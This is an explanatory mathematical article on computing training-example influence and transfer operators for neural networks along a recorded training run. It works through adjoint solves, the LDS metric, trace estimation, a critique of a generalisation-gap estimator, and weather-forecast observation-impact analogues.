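# Computing a neural network's influence and transfer operators with forward and backward solves along its training run

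## What a training run is, and what it means for an example to influence a prediction

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the correct ones. Training data attribution is the study of how those examples shaped the finished network. The basic counterfactual question is how the prediction on a test input would change if one training example were missing or counted for less. People use the answer to find mislabelled or poisoned data, decide which data to keep, or explain an odd prediction.

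One way to compute an example's influence on a prediction is to use a record of the training run. A run traces a path through the space of possible weights, and small changes to the run obey linear differential equations along that path. A computer can solve those equations forwards or backwards in time without retraining the network.

### Removing an example, or turning it down

The direct method is leave-one-out retraining: train on the full set $S$, train again from scratch without example $j$, and subtract.

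$$\Delta_j = f(w_{S\setminus j}) - f(w_S)$$

Here $w_S$ denotes the final weights after training on $S$, and $f$ is any number computed from the trained network, such as its loss on a test input (the penalty for being wrong). Measuring the influence of all $n$ examples by retraining takes $n$ further training runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls computationally prohibitive for large datasets.

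In practice $n$ runs are not enough either. Two runs on identical data end in different networks if their random seeds differ, since the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. In an experiment with a small network on the UCI Concrete dataset, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this variation was much larger than the effect of removing any single example. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation near zero, and they agreed only after averaging over a very large number of seeds. To measure the effects of 50 removals on GPT2-small, a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and trained 51 models for each, one on all the data and 50 with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

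Infinitesimal reweighting replaces the removal with something a derivative can capture. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$, and put a dial $\lambda$ on example $j$:

$$L^{\lambda}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\ell_j(w)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary training loss $L_S$, and at $\lambda = 1$ example $j$ is removed. The influence of $j$ on $f$ is the derivative of $f$ after training with respect to $\lambda$, evaluated at $\lambda = 0$. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) collects these derivatives in an influence matrix, whose entry $I_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes as we reduce the weight on example $j$. A positive entry means that training on $j$ reduced the loss on $i$. Sign conventions vary. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, adds a small weight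 to an example's loss and multiplies the resulting derivative by $-1/n$, which gives the same estimate of the effect of removing the example.

The derivative is also useful for predicting the effect of removing a group of examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the training set as a vector of data weights, all equal to one in a normal run. The gradient of $f$ at that point has one entry per example, and to first order, deleting any subset changes $f$ by minus the sum of its members' entries.

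But a derivative at $\lambda = 0$ is still not a removal. Write $q(\lambda)$ for the value of $f$ after training with the dial at $\lambda$. If $q$ is smooth enough, Taylor's theorem gives the gap exactly:

$$q(1) - q(0) = q'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-\lambda)\,q''(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

The integral is the contribution of the response's curvature as the example's weight falls from slightly reduced to zero, and it can be large enough to matter. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares removal with upweighting at several strengths, using a logistic regression model on small images of clothing that is simple enough for the exact effect of any change to be computed. The two interventions ranked the training examples differently. Neither ranking contained an approximation error, so the rankings differed because the interventions themselves have different effects.

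### The run as a path

Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, moves the weights a short way down the slope of the loss at each step, $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L_S(w_k)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As the steps shrink, the sequence of weights approaches a smooth curve $w(t)$ that solves

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L_S(w)$$

This differential equation is called gradient flow. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Differentiating ODE solutions* describe Euler's method, which turns a differential equation into discrete steps. Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to gradient flow with time step $\eta$. The training trajectory is the curve that gradient flow follows, or the sequence of weights that a real run passed through. Practical optimisers add random batches and momentum, so gradient flow is an idealisation of them, but it is a convenient starting point.

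Besides the weights, we track the network's outputs on all training examples, stacked into one vector $u$. The training loss is a function $\Phi(u)$ of these outputs, and we call its gradient $g = \nabla_u \Phi$ the output gradient. For squared loss with targets $y$, $g$ is $(u-y)/n$, the current errors divided by $n$, so we can think of $g$ as the error signal that drives training.

The Jacobian $J_S = \partial u/\partial w$ has a row for each training output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. $J_Q$ is the corresponding matrix for a set $Q$ of test inputs. The chain rule gives $\nabla L_S = J_S^{\top} g$, so gradient flow becomes $dw/dt = -J_S^{\top} g$.

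Nobody stores this matrix for a large network. With 50,000 training images, ten outputs per image and a modest ten million weights, $J_S$ has five trillion entries. That is 20 terabytes at four bytes each, and the entries change at every step. What makes the subject workable is that two kinds of product with the Jacobian are cheap:

- The Jacobian-vector product (JVP), $J_S v$, is the rate of change of all outputs when the weights move in direction $v$. Forward-mode differentiation computes it by carrying a derivative along with the ordinary evaluation of the network.
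- The vector-Jacobian product (VJP), $J_S^{\top} a$, is the gradient with respect to the weights of the weighted sum of outputs $a^{\top}u$. Reverse-mode differentiation, better known as backpropagation, computes it by working from the outputs back to the weights.

A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) or vector-Jacobian product (VJP) takes a small multiple of the compute needed to evaluate the network once on the same data. The training gradient is a VJP with $a = g$. Chen and colleagues apply the same two products to a much larger Jacobian, that of the final weights with respect to the data weights, for which one evaluation is an entire training run.

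Put the two products together and the tangent kernel appears. Since the outputs move at the rate $J_S\,dw/dt$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -K_{SS}\,g, \qquad \frac{du_Q}{dt} = -K_{QS}\,g, \qquad K_{SS} = J_S J_S^{\top}, \quad K_{QS} = J_Q J_S^{\top}$$

where $u_Q$ is the vector of test outputs. An entry of $K_{QS}$ is the inner product of two gradients, one for a test output and one for a training output. It measures how far a step taken to correct an error on the training output also moves the test output. To compute $K_{SS}\,g$ one does a VJP followed by a JVP, and neither kernel needs to exist in memory.

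A model with two weights shows how much the kernel leaves out if one looks at it only for a moment. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, start both weights at zero, and train with squared loss on two examples with target 1: the first has input $(1,0)$, the second $(1,1)$. The test input is $(0,1)$. Then

$$K_{SS} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{QS} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

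The zero means that an error on the first example never moves the test output directly. The first example still affects the test output indirectly, because fitting it changes the error that remains on the second example. Training to convergence on both examples brings the weights to $(1,0)$ and the test output to 0. Training on the second example alone brings the weights to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the test output to $\tfrac12$. We have to follow the error signal through the run to see this effect.

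The same model is also an extreme case of the difference between removing an example and reweighting it. For any $\lambda$ below 1, long enough training still fits both examples perfectly and ends at $(1,0)$. So as training continues, the first example's influence on the test output tends to zero, even though removing that example would change the output by a half.

### Linear equations along the path

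Training a deep network is a nonlinear process, but small departures from a run that has already happened are linear. The reason lies in the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 L_S$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It gives the change in the gradient when the weights shift slightly: $\nabla L_S(w+\delta) \approx \nabla L_S(w) + H\delta$. Suppose a second run starts a tiny distance $\delta$ away from the recorded one. Subtracting the two gradient flows leaves

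$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -H(w(t))\,\delta$$

Once we have recorded the path $w(t)$, $H(w(t))$ is a fixed function of time, and the equation is linear in the unknown $\delta$. The Hessian would have $10^{14}$ entries, even more than the Jacobian in the earlier example, but its product with a vector again takes little compute because it is the derivative of the gradient in one direction. The output gradient $g$ follows an equation of the same form along the recorded run, $dg/dt = -B K_{SS}\,g$, where $B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Phi$ with respect to the outputs (the identity divided by $n$, for squared loss).

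Both have the form $dx/dt = -A(t)\,x$. When $A$ is constant, as in the two-weight model, the solution is the matrix exponential $x(t) = e^{-At}x(0)$. In that model, one combination of the two errors decays at a rate of about 1.31 per unit of time and another at 0.19. In a deep network, the kernel changes during training. In one run that Litman and Guo measured, the change in $K_{SS}$ since the start of training peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and settled at 2.4 times.

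With time-varying coefficients the propagator takes the place of the exponential. It is the matrix $P(t,s)$ that turns the solution at time $s$ into the solution at a later time $t$:

$$x(t) = P(t,s)\,x(s), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial t}P(t,s) = -A(t)\,P(t,s), \qquad P(s,s) = \text{identity}$$

For a run made of small discrete steps, it is roughly a product of factors $(\text{identity} - \eta A_k)$, one per step, with the latest on the left. The order matters because the matrices $A_k$ from different steps generally do not commute.

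Reweighting an example calls for one more ingredient. It does not nudge the weights once at the start; it gives them a slight extra push at every moment of training. Such a push enters the equation as a source term $b(t)$, so that $dx/dt = -A(t)\,x + b(t)$. The variation-of-constants formula gives the solution:

$$x(T) = P(T,0)\,x(0) + \int_0^T P(T,\tau)\,b(\tau)\,d\tau$$

A savings account with a changing interest rate works the same way. Each deposit grows from its own date at the rates that apply afterwards, and the final balance is the sum of the grown deposits. In training, the propagator carries each push from its time $\tau$ to the end of the run, and the results add up. Later training may amplify a push or nearly erase it, so when an example acts can matter as much as the size of its push.

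We can use the formula without forming the matrix it contains. To find $x(T)$, we step a single vector forward along the record, computing one product $A(t)x$ at each step. When there are many examples and only one prediction, we can use a similar solve that goes backwards from the end of the run.

### Scoring predicted influence

Noise in training hides the effect of removing a single example, so the usual test of an attribution method removes many at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this test. To compute it, we draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. For each subset, we predict the output on a test input by adding up the method's scores for the examples in the subset, then train a network on the subset to get the actual output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual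 outputs across subsets, averaged over test inputs.

Take four examples a, b, c and d with scores 3, 1, 0 and −2, where a higher score means that including the example should raise the output. Suppose four retrainings give these results:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| b, d | −1 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
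| c, d | −2 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |

The method has swapped the last two, so the Spearman formula gives $1 - 6\cdot 2/(4\cdot 15) = 0.8$. Multiplying every score by a hundred leaves the LDS at 0.8. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right size.

Random seeds also complicate this test. Researchers usually compare predictions with the average output over several retrainings per subset, so $M$ subsets and $R$ seeds take $MR$ runs; *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets. Averaging over a few seeds leaves some noise in the target, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) quantified its effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If $r$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance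 due to subsets, the noise multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+r/R}$. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, they estimated a median $r$ of 3.43, which would limit even perfect predictions to a correlation of about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For a language model on a question-answering task, $r$ was only 0.19, so with five seeds the noise would barely lower the correlation. An LDS of 0.7 can therefore be close to the maximum in one experiment and well below it in another.

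Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing all the randomness, so that the retraining differs from the original run only in its data. This suits calculations along a recorded path, which concern one run rather than an average over possible runs.

Influence operators give the effect that reweighting a training example would have had on the finished network, so they describe a neighbouring run that never happened. The transfer operators of Litman and Guo show how the error signal $g$ in the actual run reached the test outputs.

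## Influence along the training path: one solve per example or one per prediction

To find the influence of example $j$, we turn its dial slightly and follow the change in the weights through the run. With the dial at $\lambda$, gradient flow descends the reweighted loss $L^{\lambda}$, and the weights take a new path $w^{\lambda}(t)$ from the same starting point:

$$\frac{dw^{\lambda}}{dt} = -\nabla L_S(w^{\lambda}) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla \ell_j(w^{\lambda}), \qquad w^{\lambda}(0) = w(0)$$

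Let $v(t)$ be the derivative of $w^{\lambda}(t)$ with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 0$. We get an equation for $v$ by differentiating both sides. The chain rule turns the first term into $-Hv$. The second term is $\lambda$ times a gradient that itself depends on $\lambda$, but at $\lambda = 0$ only the derivative of the factor $\lambda$ survives. The result is the forward sensitivity equation:

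$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -H(w(t))\,v + \frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell_j(w(t)), \qquad v(0) = 0$$

The source term has a plus sign because turning example $j$ down takes away some of its push along $-\nabla\ell_j/n$. The Hessian term then carries the accumulated difference forward, shrinking it in directions where the loss curves upwards and amplifying it where the loss curves downwards. (Near a minimum with positive curvature, $v$ eventually settles where the two terms balance, at $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j/n$, which is the classical influence function.)

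At the end of the run, the influence of $j$ on a number $f$ is $\nabla f(w(T))^{\top} v(T)$. The equation for $v$ does not depend on $f$, so one forward solve covers every prediction. For a set of test outputs, the Jacobian-vector product $J_Q\,v(T)$ gives all the influences. Litman and Guo state the equation for any weighted combination of examples, so finding the first-order effect of reducing a group's weight also takes one solve, with the members' gradients summed in the source.

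### Solving backwards

Usually we have one puzzling prediction and want to know which of the $n$ examples were responsible. That would take $n$ forward solves, all with the same Hessian and each with a different source. We can avoid the repetition with a vector $p(t)$ that gives the value, at the end of the run, of a small nudge to the weights at time $t$. If we nudge the weights by $\delta$ at time $t$ and then let training continue, $f$ changes by $p(t)^{\top}\delta$ to first order. In terms of the propagator, $p(t) = P(T,t)^{\top}\nabla f(w(T))$, and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

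$$\frac{dp}{dt} = H(w(t))\,p, \qquad p(T) = \nabla f(w(T))$$

We know $p$ only at the end of training, so we have to integrate from $T$ down to 0. The Hessian term makes $p$ grow in directions of positive curvature as $t$ increases, so $p$ decays in those directions when we integrate backward. In terms of the time remaining, $s = T - t$, the equation is $dp/ds = -Hp$, which has the same damping as the forward solve.

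To connect $p$ to the influence of example $j$, we follow its inner product with $v$ along the run:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d}{dt}\langle p, v\rangle &= \Big\langle \frac{dp}{dt}, v\Big\rangle + \Big\langle p, \frac{dv}{dt}\Big\rangle \\
&= \langle Hp, v\rangle + \Big\langle p,\, -Hv + \frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell_j\Big\rangle \\
&= \langle Hp, v\rangle - \langle p, Hv\rangle + \frac{1}{n}\langle p, \nabla\ell_j\rangle \\
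&= \frac{1}{n}\langle p, \nabla\ell_j\rangle
\end{aligned}$$

The Hessian terms cancel because $H$ is symmetric. Now integrate from 0 to $T$. At the lower end $v(0) = 0$, and at the upper end $\langle p(T), v(T)\rangle$ is exactly the influence we want:

$$\text{influence of } j \text{ on } f = \frac{1}{n}\int_0^T \big\langle p(t), \nabla\ell_j(w(t))\big\rangle\,dt$$

The vector $v$ no longer appears. The example enters only through its gradient along the recorded path, and $p$ depends on the prediction but not on which example we choose. One backward solve therefore gives the influence of every example on one prediction.

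We can watch this happen in the two-weight model. Its test output is simply $w_2$, so $p(T) = (0,1)$. The first example's gradient has only a first component, and at the end of the run its inner product with $p$ is zero. One unit of time earlier, $p$ is about $(-0.25, 0.67)$. A nudge that raises $w_1$ at that moment makes the output on the second example too high, and the training that remains corrects this partly by lowering $w_2$. All of the first example's influence on the test output comes through this indirect route. Here is how it compares with actual removal for runs of different lengths, where removal leaves the second example's weight at $1/n$:

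| Length of run $T$ | Test output | Influence of first example | Actual change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.057 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.434 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.490 |

The derivative accounts for 85% of the removal effect in the shortest run and 6% in the longest. The solves compute the derivative exactly in all four rows, so the rest of the effect comes from the curvature term in Taylor's theorem.

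Engineers have long used backward equations like this to steer systems that change over time. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Younes, 2025) derives one for a network with a continuum of layers and notes that the optimal control literature calls it the adjoint method. In optimal control, the quantity that evolves is the state, the adjustable input is the control, and $p$ is the costate. For Younes, the state is the signal passing through the network and the control is the weights, whereas in a training run the weights are the state and the dials on the examples are the control. Replacing the layer function with $-\nabla L_S(w)$ turns Younes's costate equation into $dp/dt = Hp$.

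### Counting the solves

To compute the influence of $n$ examples on $m$ predictions, we can run $n$ forward solves or $m$ backward ones, whichever is fewer. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes give the general rule for differential equations with $N$ parameters. Forward sensitivities take about $N$ times as much computation as the original solution, while the adjoint method takes about twice as much for any $N$, provided there is a single number to differentiate. Liu, García Atienza and Guo (2026), in *An adjoint method for training data-driven reduced-order models*, give the same factor of roughly two for fitting compact models of physical simulations. In our problem the parameters are the dials, so $N$ is the size of the training set.

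The multiple is somewhat higher for a network, because every step needs second derivatives. A backward step takes one Hessian-vector product, $Hp$, and the $n$ inner products $\langle p, \nabla\ell_j\rangle$. Each inner product is the rate at which $\ell_j$ changes as the weights move in direction $p$, so one Jacobian-vector product of the list of training losses gives all $n$ of them without computing a separate gradient for each example.

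Memory is the larger difference. A forward solve can run alongside training, using the current weights and then discarding them. A backward solve starts when training has finished and needs $H(w(t))$ at every earlier time, so it needs the weights from the whole run. Storing ten million weights at four bytes each for 10,000 steps takes 400 gigabytes. The MIT notes describe the usual remedy, checkpointing, which saves the state at only some times and recomputes the stretches between them when the backward solve reaches them. If we save every hundredth step, we hold 100 checkpoints and one stretch of 100 steps at a time, about 8 gigabytes in all, but we have to repeat the training computation once.

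There is also a cheap check on whether a backward solve has gone wrong. Turn down every dial together by $\lambda$. This multiplies the whole loss by $1-\lambda$, so the weights follow the same path more slowly and stop at $w((1-\lambda)T)$. Differentiating at $\lambda = 0$ gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^n (\text{influence of } j \text{ on } f) = T\,\big\langle \nabla f(w(T)), \nabla L_S(w(T))\big\rangle$$

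The right-hand side can be computed without a solve. In the two-weight model at $T = 1$, the two examples have influences of 0.057 and −0.145 on the test output. These sum to −0.088, which matches the right-hand side.

The influence matrix needs more care. Its entry $I_{ij}$ concerns the loss on training example $i$, so there are $n$ predictions as well as $n$ examples. Litman and Guo write that "a single backward sensitivity solve produces every entry". Their own Theorem G.12 contradicts this. It defines a separate backward solution $p_i$ for each $i$, started from the gradient of the loss on example $i$ at the final weights:

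$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = H p_i, \quad p_i(T) = \nabla \ell_i(w(T)), \qquad I_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\int_0^T \langle p_i(t), \nabla\ell_j(w(t))\rangle\,dt$$

(We take the test loss to be the same function as the training loss; Litman and Guo allow a different one.) One backward solve gives row $i$, so the whole matrix takes $n$ solves. With 50,000 training images, that is 50,000 backward passes through the run, each requiring more computation than the training itself. Using forward solves doesn't reduce the number, because each gives only one column.

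### The trace in one solve

Sometimes we need only the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries $I_{ii}$. Each $I_{ii}$ is the self-influence of example $i$, the rate at which the loss on that example rises as we stop training on it. Since the backward equation is linear, we can combine many starting vectors into one solve, and if we give those vectors random signs, we can recover the trace from the result.

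Draw $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ independently, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Start the backward solve from $p(T) = \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla\ell_i(w(T))$. By linearity, $p(t) = \sum_i \epsilon_i\,p_i(t)$ throughout. Then weight the examples' gradients by the same signs inside the integral:

$$\frac{1}{n}\int_0^T \Big\langle p(t), \sum_{j=1}^n \epsilon_j\nabla\ell_j(w(t))\Big\rangle\,dt = \sum_{i,j}\epsilon_i\epsilon_j\,I_{ij}$$

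When $i = j$, the product of signs is always 1, so the diagonal entries are unchanged. When $i \neq j$, the product is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so it averages to zero. The expected value over the draw of signs is therefore $\sum_i I_{ii}$. This is Hutchinson's trace estimator, from a 1990 paper on smoothing splines that Litman and Guo cite in connection with their optimiser.

The off-diagonal entries contribute zero on average, but they give a single draw a variance of $\sum_{i<j}(I_{ij}+I_{ji})^2$. If the matrix is roughly symmetric, with diagonal entries of size $a$ and off-diagonal ones of size $c$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2}\,c/a$ times the trace, for any large $n$. When examples affect one another a tenth as strongly as they affect themselves, a single solve is accurate to about 14%. When they affect one another equally strongly, one solve is nearly useless,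 with an error of about 140%. Averaging 100 draws brings that error down to 14% and still takes far fewer than 50,000 solves.

### From the trace to the generalisation gap

Litman and Guo want the trace because it is connected to the generalisation gap, the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Their argument starts with examples drawn independently from one distribution. If we replace example $i$ with a fresh draw and retrain, the new network has never seen example $i$, so we can treat example $i$ as new data for that network. The expected gap is therefore exactly the expected rise in the loss on example $i$ after this replacement, averaged over $i$.

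As it stands, this would take $n$ retrainings. Litman and Guo substitute the derivative for the retraining, so that the rise in loss on example $i$ becomes $I_{ii}$ and the estimate of the gap becomes

$$\widehat{\Gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n I_{ii}$$

The estimate is appealing because it would measure overfitting from a single training run, with no held-out data. They call it unbiased, meaning that its average over random training sets equals the true gap.

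Their own expansion does not support that. It applies the Taylor formula for removing an example to the loss on that same example. Deleting example $i$ raises its loss by $I_{ii}$ plus a remainder, which is the integral over the response's curvature.

The estimate is unbiased only if the integral averages to zero, apart from a correction for the difference between deleting an example and replacing it. Nothing in the derivation ensures this. The random signs give an unbiased estimate of the trace, but the trace itself may still be a biased estimate of the gap.

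Ordinary least squares is a good place to test the claim, because we can work out both sides by hand. Each example has a leverage $h$ between 0 and 1, the distance its fitted value moves when we move its own target by one unit. The leverages average to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Train to convergence, and let $e$ be the remaining error on some example. Its self-influence is $h e^2$. If we delete the example and refit, its error grows to $e/(1-h)$, so its loss rises by $\tfrac12 e^2\big(1/(1-h)^2 - 1\big)$. With $e = 1$:

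| Leverage $h$ | Self-influence | Actual rise in loss | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 2% |

The remainder is positive in every row, so averaging over examples or datasets cannot cancel it. The bias is negligible with few weights and many examples, but the estimate misses almost the entire gap when there are nearly as many weights as examples.

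If a network fits every label in a noisy dataset exactly under squared loss, its estimated gap is zero, although its loss on new data could be large. Litman and Guo's theory is about networks with more weights than training examples, which can fit even random labels. When such a network fits example $i$ exactly, the gradient of that example's squared loss is zero at the final weights. Then $p_i(T) = 0$, and the backward equation keeps $p_i$ at zero for the whole run, so row $i$ of the influence matrix is zero, including its diagonal entry. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient never quite reaches zero, but it becomes very small on examples that the network classifies with confidence.

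A further wrinkle concerns the word "centered", which Litman and Guo attach to this trace. Elsewhere in the paper they multiply the matrix by $C_n$, the identity minus a matrix with every entry equal to $1/n$, and divide the trace by $n-1$. The formula in their Corollary G.13 leaves $C_n$ out. Centring has a sensible purpose. Turning one example down also lowers the total weight of the data, which slows training slightly, and $C_n$ compensates by raising the weights of the others. The slow-motion identity gives the size of the correction:

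$$\mathrm{tr}(I\,C_n) = \mathrm{tr}(I) - T\,\|\nabla L_S(w(T))\|^2$$

The correction disappears as training converges, so centring cannot fix the estimate for a network that fits its data exactly. Centring does make the formula exactly unbiased in at least one case, when a single constant is fitted to $n$ noisy numbers by least squares and trained to convergence.

The centred estimate also works over a very short window. For one gradient step of size $\eta$, it is $\eta/(n-1)$ times the variance of the examples' gradients, with an error of order $\eta^2$. Litman and Guo's proposed optimiser uses this one-step version, computed on each batch, and updates a weight only when the squared average gradient exceeds a threshold set by the variance. Their case for the optimiser therefore does not depend on the full-run trace, where the remainder can build up over the whole run.

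### Weather forecasters had the same problem

Meteorologists have used backward solves for more than twenty years to estimate which observations improve a forecast. A forecasting centre corrects its previous forecast with new observations to better estimate the current state of the atmosphere, then runs the next forecast from there. Langland and Baker (2004), in *Estimation of observation impact using the NAVDAS adjoint system*, traced the error in 24-hour forecasts from the US Navy's global model back to the observations that went into them.

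*Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates of observation impact* (Gelaro, Langland and Todling, 2009) describes the method. An observation's departure is the difference between the measured value and the value the previous forecast predicted. Running the adjoint of the forecast model backwards, and then the adjoint of the correction step, gives a sensitivity for each observation. The impact of an observation is its departure times its sensitivity, and the impact of an instrument is the sum over its observations. One run gives the impacts of all the observations and takes about as much computation as rerunning the correction and the forecast. The departures correspond to the examples' gradients, and the sensitivities to $p$. In the two systems the paper compares, only about 50 to 54% of the observations reduced the forecast error.

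In July 2005, the first-order version of this calculation overstated the benefit of the observations to NASA's system by roughly a factor of two. *First-order and higher-order approximations of observation impact* attributes this to two things: the error measure is quadratic, and the corrected state lies close to its minimum. If the error is $c\,x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum, moving to the minimum lowers the error by $c\,x^2$, but a straight-line estimate using the starting slope of $2cx$ gives a reduction of $2c\,x^2$.

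Self-influence has the same quadratic shape, but removing the example moves the network away from the minimum instead of toward it. The network already fits the example, so it starts at the minimum, where the slope is zero. The linear estimate of self-influence is therefore also zero.

Forecasters can improve their estimates by combining the gradients before and after the change, which is exact for a quadratic. Langland and Baker's formula does this with one forecast from the uncorrected state and one from the corrected state. Gelaro and colleagues found that the higher-order estimates came within about 15% of the true values. The method takes forecasters little computation because one pair of forecasts serves for all the observations. To use it for self-influence, we would need a gradient for each example from a network trained without that example, which would again require $n$ retrainings.

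Forecasters have also checked their estimates against the equivalent of retraining, in which they withhold an instrument and rerun the whole system. For most instruments, the two methods agreed fairly well globally but less well in the tropics. Withholding some observations also changed the value of the others. In an experiment that removed satellite wind measurements, the share of the benefit due to tropical weather balloons rose from 28% to 47%. The infrared sounder AIRS, which was useful in the full system, began to make the forecasts worse. An adjoint estimate assumes that all the other observations are present. The influence of a training example has the same limitation, so a low score may only mean that other examples have the same effect.

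## Transfer operators, and how they differ from influence

The transfer operators of Litman and Guo take the error signal on the training examples at the start of a stretch of training and give how far the test outputs have moved by its end. A transfer operator and an influence can differ by more than 40%, even for a model with a single weight. They are easy to confuse because both are computed by integrating a linear equation along the recorded path.

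### Following the error signal

When the training outputs move by a small amount $du$, the error signal $g$ changes by $B\,du$, since $B$ holds the second derivatives of $\Phi$. The outputs move at the rate $-K_{SS}\,g$, which gives the equation stated earlier:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = B\,\frac{du}{dt} = -B\,K_{SS}\,g$$

Let $P(t,s)$ be the propagator of this equation, so that $g(t) = P(t,s)\,g(s)$. With one training example and squared loss, $P$ is the fraction of the error at time $s$ that remains at time $t$.

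The test outputs move at the rate $-K_{QS}\,g$. We substitute $P(\tau,s)\,g(s)$ for $g(\tau)$ and integrate over a window from $s$ to $T$. Since $g(s)$ doesn't depend on $\tau$, it comes out of the integral:

$$u_Q(T) - u_Q(s) = -G\,g(s), \qquad G = \int_s^T K_{QS}(\tau)\,P(\tau,s)\,d\tau$$

This $G$ is the transfer operator. Repeating the step with $K_{SS}$ in place of $K_{QS}$ gives its counterpart for the training outputs:

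$$u(T) - u(s) = -D\,g(s), \qquad D = \int_s^T K_{SS}(\tau)\,P(\tau,s)\,d\tau$$

A third matrix accounts for the loss. By the chain rule, $\Phi$ changes at the rate $g^{\top}du/dt = -g^{\top}K_{SS}\,g$. Integrating in the same way gives

$$\Phi(u(s)) - \Phi(u(T)) = g(s)^{\top}\,W\,g(s), \qquad W = \int_s^T P(\tau,s)^{\top}K_{SS}(\tau)\,P(\tau,s)\,d\tau$$

Litman and Guo call $W$ the cumulative dissipation Gramian. All three matrices are too large to store for a real network, but forward and backward solves can compute the product of each matrix with a vector.

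The three identities are exact for gradient flow, whatever the architecture and however much the kernel changes during training. The same derivation applies to a network that has memorised random labels and fails on every test input, so the identities alone don't explain why a network generalises.

In the two-weight model from earlier, the transfer operator over the first unit of time is $G = (-0.158,\ 0.655)$. The initial error signal is $g(0) = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the test output moves by $-G\,g(0) = 0.249$, as in the earlier table. The first entry of $G$ is nonzero even though the first entry of $K_{QS}$ is zero, because the first example's initial error affects the test output by changing the second example's error. This effect lowered the test output by 0.079, while the second example's initial error raised it by 0.328. The dissipation Gramian gives $g(0)^{\top}W\,g(0) = 0.447$,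 the part of the initial loss of 0.5 that training removed.

We can also join windows. For any time $m$ between $s$ and $T$,

$$G(T,s) = G(m,s) + G(T,m)\,P(m,s)$$

The first term covers movement before $m$, and the second carries the error that remains at $m$ through the rest of the run. Over a short step of length $\eta$, $G$ is approximately $\eta$ times the instantaneous kernel $K_{QS}$.

### Error signals that don't reach the test outputs

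Since $K_{SS} = J_S J_S^{\top}$, we can write the quadratic form of $W$ as an integral of squares:

$$h^{\top}W\,h = \int_s^T \big\|J_S(\tau)^{\top}P(\tau,s)\,h\big\|^2\,d\tau$$

So $W$ has no negative eigenvalues, and if $Wh = 0$, the vector inside the norm is zero throughout the window. The integral for $G$ contains the same vector, because $K_{QS}\,P\,h = J_Q\,(J_S^{\top}P\,h)$. Hence $Gh = 0$ as well, since an error signal that never moves the weights cannot affect the test outputs.

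Litman and Guo call the null space of $W$ the reservoir and its range the signal channel. The reservoir is central to their explanation of benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on new data. They argue that the noise lies in the reservoir, where it cannot affect a test prediction.

For most large networks, however, there is no exact reservoir. If $J_S$ has full row rank, then $J_S^{\top}$ sends every nonzero vector to a nonzero vector. The propagator is always invertible, so $P\,h$ is nonzero for every nonzero $h$, and $h^{\top}Wh$ is therefore positive. The earlier network has ten million weights and only 500,000 training outputs, so we would normally expect full row rank. *eNTK eigenvalue spectrum*, a reading note that rederives the theory, treats the strict null space as an idealisation of directions with near-zero eigenvalues.

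Even where an exact reservoir exists, it cannot contain noise that the network has fitted. For $h$ in the null space, $J_S^{\top}P\,h = 0$ makes the right-hand side of the propagator's equation zero, so $P\,h$ stays equal to $h$ and $J_S^{\top}h = 0$ at every moment. The rate of change of $h^{\top}u$, which is $-(J_S^{\top}h)^{\top}(J_S^{\top}g)$, is therefore zero. Training never moves the outputs along $h$, so any label noise along $h$ is still unfitted at the end. If a network fits every label exactly, its error along the reservoir was zero from the start.

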